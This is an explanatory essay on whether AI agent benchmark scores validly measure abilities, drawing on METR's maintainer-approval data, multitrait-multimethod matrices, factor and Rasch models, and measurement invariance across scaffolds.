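FrontierSWE has only 34 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, but each may take an agent up to 20 hours. One task is to rewrite the version-control program Git in another programming language. If the 34 tasks were a random sample of such projects, the standard error of a 50 percent score could be as high as 8.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 500 tasks. Each model attempts every task five times, which reduces the error from variation between runs but not the error from the choice of tasks.

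An evaluator can also combine cheap scoring with a small amount of expert review. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 300 of 500 tasks, and maintainers review a random 60 of those 300 patches and approve 33, or 55 percent. The estimated share of tasks with an acceptable patch is

$$0.60 \times 0.55 = 0.33,$$

with a 95 percent interval of about 8 points either way. This takes 60 reviews instead of 300. It assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which the evaluator should check on a few of them. When METR did so, it found a wrongly rejected patch for only 1 of 27 issues.

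### Can a narrow task still predict the wider ability?

A defender of narrow benchmarks can accept all of this and reply that a test needn't resemble the job. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer doesn't care that the job involves no block puzzles, as long as applicants who solve them turn out to be good workers. Similarly, models that repair more bugs may also be better at design, documentation and everything else in the table.

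For maintainers' approval, it is possible to say exactly what this defence assumes. Let $p_m$ be the share of tasks on which model $m$ passes the tests, and $c_m$ the share of those passing patches that maintainers would accept. The share of tasks with an acceptable patch is then

$$r_m = p_m c_m .$$

If $c_m$ is the same for every model, the pass rate ranks the models correctly and a buyer only has to multiply it by a constant, but the ranking can be wrong if $c_m$ varies. For example, a model that passes 70 percent of the tasks, with half of those patches acceptable, produces acceptable patches for 35 percent of the tasks. A model that passes 62 percent, with 65 percent of those patches acceptable, does so for about 40 percent and should rank higher.

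In METR's data, benchmark gains sometimes matched gains in approvals and sometimes did not. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 30 to 51, and approvals also rose a lot. From 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, passes rose from 51 to 60, but approvals hardly changed because most of the newly passing patches had poor code quality. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, passes rose by only three, and the main improvement was in quality. The benchmark score therefore reflected the large improvement but was a poor guide to the two smaller ones. Five models are too few to estimate the relationship properly, and METR does not claim that people should stop using benchmarks to compare models.

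It's also unclear whether the relationship between benchmark scores and approval rates is changing. METR found that benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than approval rates (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is compatible with no difference.

Approval is only one outcome that a benchmark might predict, and others are harder to measure. In early 2025, when leading models solved 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified, METR found that experienced open-source developers took about 20 percent longer with AI tools than without them. That result is a reason not to read a benchmark score as a measure of time saved. But the experiment only compared working with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether higher-scoring models save more time.

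Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers declined to take part in a follow-up experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gain most from the tools may therefore be missing from the data, which would make the measured benefit too small. Time measurements were also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

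Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, claims that rankings on standard benchmarks poorly predict how well models handle business tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases. This is weak evidence against the defence, because the 35 configurations tested were mostly open models that are now old, and Roig's employer sells AI software to businesses. The business tasks are also a benchmark themselves, so correlating them with other benchmarks can't show how either relates to results in a real company.

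To make the defence convincing, researchers would have to measure the benchmark score and the outside result for many systems, including some as close together as those a buyer is choosing between. A correlation across five years of progress could be very high and still not help a buyer choose between two models released in the same month. The researchers should then use new models' scores to predict their outside results before anyone measures those results.

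The relationship also needs to be rechecked with each generation of models, because developers train on tasks that a program can grade. METR points out that this may improve performance on such tasks more than on work that is hard to grade automatically. Suppose that in the past, each 10-point gain on a repair benchmark came with a 5-point rise in approval from maintainers. If a developer then gains 10 points by training on thousands of similar repairs, approval might rise by only 1 point, and no one could tell this from the benchmark score alone.

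## Do scores behave like measures of an ability?

If a developer trains a model on thousands of repair tasks and only its score on a repair benchmark improves, the model probably has not become a better software engineer. When we say that a model has an ability, we claim that something fairly stable underlies its scores and also affects its results on other tasks, in other scaffolds and with other scorers. If nothing does, readers learn no more from the word "ability" than from the list of scores.

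Researchers can look for such a thing by collecting convergent and discriminant evidence from the scores of many models.

### Two abilities in two scaffolds

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations into one table, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. For agents, the traits can be abilities and the methods can be scaffolds.

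Suppose an evaluator tests 40 models on bug repair and on web research, using both scaffold A and scaffold B for each task. The invented numbers below are correlations across the 40 models. Those in brackets are reliabilities, meaning correlations with a repeat of the same test.

| | Repair, A | Research, A | Repair, B | Research, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, A | (0.85) | | | |
| Research, A | 0.40 | (0.85) | | |
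| Repair, B | 0.80 | 0.35 | (0.85) | |
| Research, B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.40 | (0.85) |

Repair scores from the two scaffolds correlate at 0.80, and so do research scores, which is convergent evidence. Repair scores correlate with research scores at only 0.40 within the same scaffold and 0.35 across scaffolds, which is discriminant evidence. This pattern supports the claim that the tests measure two abilities. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study, lists Campbell and Fiske's rules, which also require the reliabilities to be the highest values in the correlation matrix, as they are here.

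The same 40 models could have produced other patterns:

| Pair of scores | Two abilities | Mostly the scaffold | One general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ability, different scaffolds | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Different abilities, same scaffold | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Different abilities, different scaffolds | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

In the second column, a model's repair score in A predicts its research score in A much better than it predicts its repair score in B. The evaluator has mainly measured how well each model works with each scaffold. In the third column, the two repair tests agree with each other, but they agree equally well with the research tests. The evaluator may have measured something real, but she has no evidence of a separate repair ability.

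To see where these numbers come from, write the score of model $m$ on ability $a$ in scaffold $h$ as

$$X_{mah} = G_m + A_{ma} + S_{mh} + E_{mah},$$

where $G$ is the model's general level, $A$ its particular strength in that ability, $S$ its fit with the scaffold and $E$ chance. If the parts vary independently, with variances $g$, $a$, $s$ and $e$ that add up to 1, the three correlations are $g+a$, $g+s$ and $g$. The first column has $g=0.35$, $a=0.45$ and $s=0.05$. The second swaps $a$ and $s$, and the third has $g=0.75$ and $a=s=0.05$.

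The second pattern appears only when a scaffold suits some models better than others across different kinds of task. There is a hint of this in Li and colleagues' experiment, where Claude did best relative to GPT in OpenHands and worst in PI on all three benchmarks. But this comparison covers only one pair of models, and the benchmarks may not test different abilities.

### Benchmarks that agree for the wrong reason

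Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted Campbell and Fiske's method to existing benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, then compared how each pair of the remaining 48 ranked the models.

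Scores on reasoning benchmarks agreed with scores on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they agreed with one another (third column above). The researchers did not remove the effect of a general ability, which may hide smaller differences between reasoning and knowledge.

Benchmarks with the same scoring format (multiple choice, exact matching of a written answer, or a judging model) also tended to rank models alike, and sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. For example, a multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests ranked them more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers. This is the same pattern as in the second column, with the scoring format in place of the scaffold. When the researchers separated only judge-scored benchmarks from all others, a shared concept no longer predicted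 agreement.

The method can also show that a benchmark is mislabeled. BBQ, a test of social bias, has questions like this one: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so these developers may be reporting a second measure of reasoning.

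### Modelling what lies behind the scores

A latent factor model turns this reasoning into an equation. For one AI model, let $x$ be its list of benchmark scores and $f$ a shorter list of abilities that nobody observes. Then

$$x = Lf + e,$$

where $L$ contains the loadings, which specify how strongly each benchmark depends on each ability, and $e$ is whatever is peculiar to a benchmark, including error. Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations. If two benchmarks depend on a single ability with standardized loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, they should correlate at $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$.

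Item response theory works with single tasks instead of total scores. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a test-taker with ability $\theta$ succeeds on a task of difficulty $\beta$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}} .$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if ability is one unit higher and to 88 percent if it is two units higher. Because ability and difficulty are on the same scale, an evaluator can compare agents that attempted different tasks, as long as enough results link them.

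Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extended this model to coding agents by replacing $\theta$ with $\theta_m + \theta_s$, one number for the language model and one for the scaffold. They fitted it to public results from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. The extended model predicted successes better than each task's average success rate did for new pairings of language models and scaffolds that had each appeared separately in the data.

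This success is useful, but it doesn't show that each model has an ability that carries over unchanged between scaffolds. The formula has no interaction term, so it ranks models in the same order in every scaffold, even if Claude really does better in one and GPT in another. It could predict scores better than a task's average does just because some models and scaffolds are generally better than others.

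### One general factor and its rival explanations

When researchers fit factor models to many benchmarks, one factor usually dominates:

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Evidence on whether a general factor underlies models' scores comes from Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). In people, such a factor typically explains 40 to 60 percent of the variance in test scores. One early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors (comprehension, language modelling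 and reasoning) rather than one, but it covered only 29 models. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, which is limited discriminant evidence.

A general factor describes correlations among scores, and Krakauer distinguishes it from a single capacity that causes them. Only such a capacity would satisfy Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition of validity. The same correlations could arise without one if models learn from much the same text, or if the sample mixes small, old models with large, new ones.

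Release dates alone can produce a strong correlation between benchmark scores. If coding and geography scores both rise every year for unrelated reasons, they will correlate across models from different years. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about benchmarks that span long periods.

Krakauer subtracted the time trend from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The main factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, and every correlation stayed positive. Release dates therefore explain part of the factor in his data but not most of it.

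He also argues that models are becoming more specialised, partly because most correlations turn negative once he removes the general factor. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five benchmarks depend on the factor almost equally, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation has to be $-1/(5-1) = -0.25$, and he found $-0.24$. His other evidence is that the factor's share drops to 64 percent in the newest group, which has only four models.

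Model size is the best-studied of the rival explanations. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by the company Hugging Face. It split performance into a general factor and a part specific to each of six benchmarks. The general factor rose steadily with model size, while most of the specific parts hardly did.

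The part of the scores specific to instruction following, by contrast, was much higher in models that had been trained to follow instructions (instruction tuning) and had little to do with model size. If size and training affect different parts of the scores, one general ability does not fully explain them. But people chose which models to build and submit, so the tuned models may also differ from the others in other ways.

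The general factor also gives a different list of top models from the leaderboard's average. The two rankings agree well overall (rank correlation 0.86), but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1 percent is also in the top 1 percent on the general factor.

### Separating ability from size

Is the general factor just size under another name? Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it largely is, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" that treats size as a cause of ability and ability as a cause of scores. For model $j$ with $n_j$ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), it can be written as

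$$f_j = w \log n_j + u_j, \qquad x_j = L f_j + e_j .$$

The first equation predicts a model's level of each ability from its size. The term $u_j$ is how much better or worse the model is than predicted, perhaps because of its training data. The second equation is the ordinary factor model. Suppose two models both have 8 billion parameters. If one is much better at every kind of logic puzzle, size can't explain the difference, so it is part of $u_j$. If that model is better at only one set of puzzles, the difference is part of $e_j$.

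Kearns also transforms the scores, because accuracy can't rise in a straight line from guessing to 100 percent. If $b$ is a model's accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing, the transformed score is, apart from a change of scale,

$$\log\frac{b-c}{1-b} .$$

On a task with two options, accuracies of 60, 75 and 95 percent become −1.4, 0 and 2.2.

The data are the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice puzzles. One subtask is to detect sarcasm, and another is to track objects as people swap them. Kearns first compared four versions of the factor model, with and without the size term and with and without the transformation, each with five factors.

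In the simplest version of the model, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the subtasks shared. In the full version, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size and that the new model removes it. However, the version with transformed scores but no size term gave almost the same split, 41, 37 and 14 percent. The transformation therefore broke up the dominant factor, and the size term had little effect.

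The even split doesn't rule out a general ability either. The model lets its factors correlate, so the correlations may account for whatever the factors share. All three large factors also still rise with size. The size term improved the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters, but other measures of fit became slightly worse.

In the second test, Kearns hid one subtask at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used the lower-scoring 80 percent of models to predict the hidden scores of the top 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method that extracts abilities without allowing for measurement error, and 3.56 for model size alone. Kearns's method beat the earlier one on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about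 70 percent of that difference came from a single subtask on the order of events.

Model size explains only part of the correlation between subtasks. When Kearns subtracted the score that size predicted from each subtask score, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Longer training, better data or a common ability could account for the remaining correlation.

A larger model may also have more of a real ability because it is larger, so the differences in scores that size explains should not all be treated as irrelevant. Similarly, older children read better than younger ones. A researcher can subtract the effect of age to compare children with others of the same age, but that doesn't make the older children's greater reading ability any less real.

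### From quizzes to agents

Little of this evidence comes from systems that use tools. Desai and colleagues excluded every benchmark that needed more than one exchange, and the Open LLM Leaderboard closed in 2025 partly because its benchmarks didn't test the skills of agents. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) is an exception. It varies model and scaffold separately on the same scientific tasks and estimates a profile of abilities for each model in each environment.

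A factor found in quiz scores may not carry over to agents. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a model's answers to questions may be a poor guide to how safely it acts as an agent, because its input inside a scaffold is far longer and more complicated.

Sceptics have a more basic objection to using tests designed for people, which is that a model's skills may not occur together in the way a person's do. An examiner who sets twenty hard physics problems doesn't also check whether the candidate can copy a number correctly or notice that a file is empty, because almost anyone who can do the physics can do those things. Tests for people rely on such links between skills. If the links differ in models, the same twenty problems could support a broad conclusion about a person but only a narrow one about a model.

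The clearest evidence that scores may not measure the intended trait comes from questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dorner and colleagues gave three language models a standard personality test. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers could look consistent by the usual statistic, but they didn't group into the five traits that the test finds in people. Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality (*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, 2025). The scores didn't match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and some were negatively related to it.

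These results are about attitudes rather than abilities, so they are a reason to check capability tests but can't show that those tests fail. Some evidence also points the other way. Ge and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which task difficulty for models rose linearly with the logarithm of the time people need. For those tasks, at least, what was hard for people also tended to be hard for models.

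### Checking that a task keeps its meaning

Measurement invariance is the condition that test-takers with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) writes it as

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w),$$

where $x$ is the score, $w$ the trait and $v$ the group. In a factor model, a researcher estimates the loadings and the baseline score of each item separately in each group. Under the weaker form of invariance only the loadings must match, and under the stronger form the baselines must match too. If they differ by more than chance allows, then, as *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) explains, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in the two groups.

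The groups can also be two scaffolds. Suppose one task requires the agent to find an error near the end of a very long log, and scaffold B truncates long outputs. In the Rasch model, the task might have a difficulty of 0 in scaffold A and 2 in scaffold B, while all other tasks keep the same difficulty. A model with an ability of 0 would pass the task half the time in A but only 12 percent of the time in B. The task measures the ability to read a log in A and the ability to work around the missing part of the log in B. If *every* task became harder by 2, the evaluator could attribute the change to the scaffold as a whole, and comparisons between models would still hold.

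To test whether tasks measure the same thing in two scaffolds, the evaluator runs the same models in both and fits the Rasch model twice, once with a single difficulty for each task and once with a separate difficulty for each task in each scaffold. If the separate difficulties predict held-out attempts better, some tasks do not measure the same thing in both scaffolds. She can then repair those tasks, drop them, or restrict her claim to one scaffold.

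Such a test needs a lot of data. If 40 models each attempt a task once in both scaffolds and about half succeed, the difference between the two difficulties has a standard error of about 0.45, even if the models' abilities are already known. Only a difference of about 0.9 or more would be distinguishable from chance, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of success to 71 percent. With 60 tasks and the usual 5 percent threshold, about three would appear to differ by chance alone.

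It is harder still to tell whether a task is unusually easy for one model family, such as Claude models compared with GPT models of the same overall ability, perhaps because their developer trained them on similar tasks. A family may have only a handful of recent models, and because they resemble one another, they provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Running more attempts per model would reduce the noise in the scores but wouldn't make up for having so few models.

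### Is prediction enough?

A pragmatist can avoid all these difficulties by not claiming that scores measure an ability. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which a user can treat as a convenient summary. If the index predicts how many support requests an agent will resolve, the user doesn't need to know whether a general ability exists.

Problems arise when the configuration changes. In the earlier example, 50 units of a benchmark's variance come from the construct, 40 from something irrelevant and 10 from chance. Suppose that each point of the construct adds one point to a company's resolution rate, and the irrelevant part adds nothing. Across the agents the company has already tried, a 10-point higher score then goes with a resolution rate that is 5 points higher on average, because only half of the variance in scores comes from the construct.

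If the company then changes scaffolds, the score may rise by 10 points only because the new scaffold formats its answers in a way that the benchmark's scorer gives more credit. The old formula, which was accurate for the earlier mix of agents, predicts 5 more resolved requests per hundred, but the true gain is zero. If the company instead installs a better model that raises the construct by 10 points, the formula again predicts a gain of 5, but the true gain is 10.

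The pragmatist would reply that evaluators should collect new outcomes and refit the relationship after every change. This is sensible for support requests, because a company can try the new agent on a hundred of them and count the successes. It doesn't work for an outcome too harmful to wait for, such as a serious cyberattack, or for a scaffold that nobody has built yet. Ge and colleagues' predictor also can't make predictions for a model or scaffold that is missing from its data. In those cases, an evaluator predicting from old scores has to judge which part of them will carry over to the new configuration, and that requires a view of what the scores measure.
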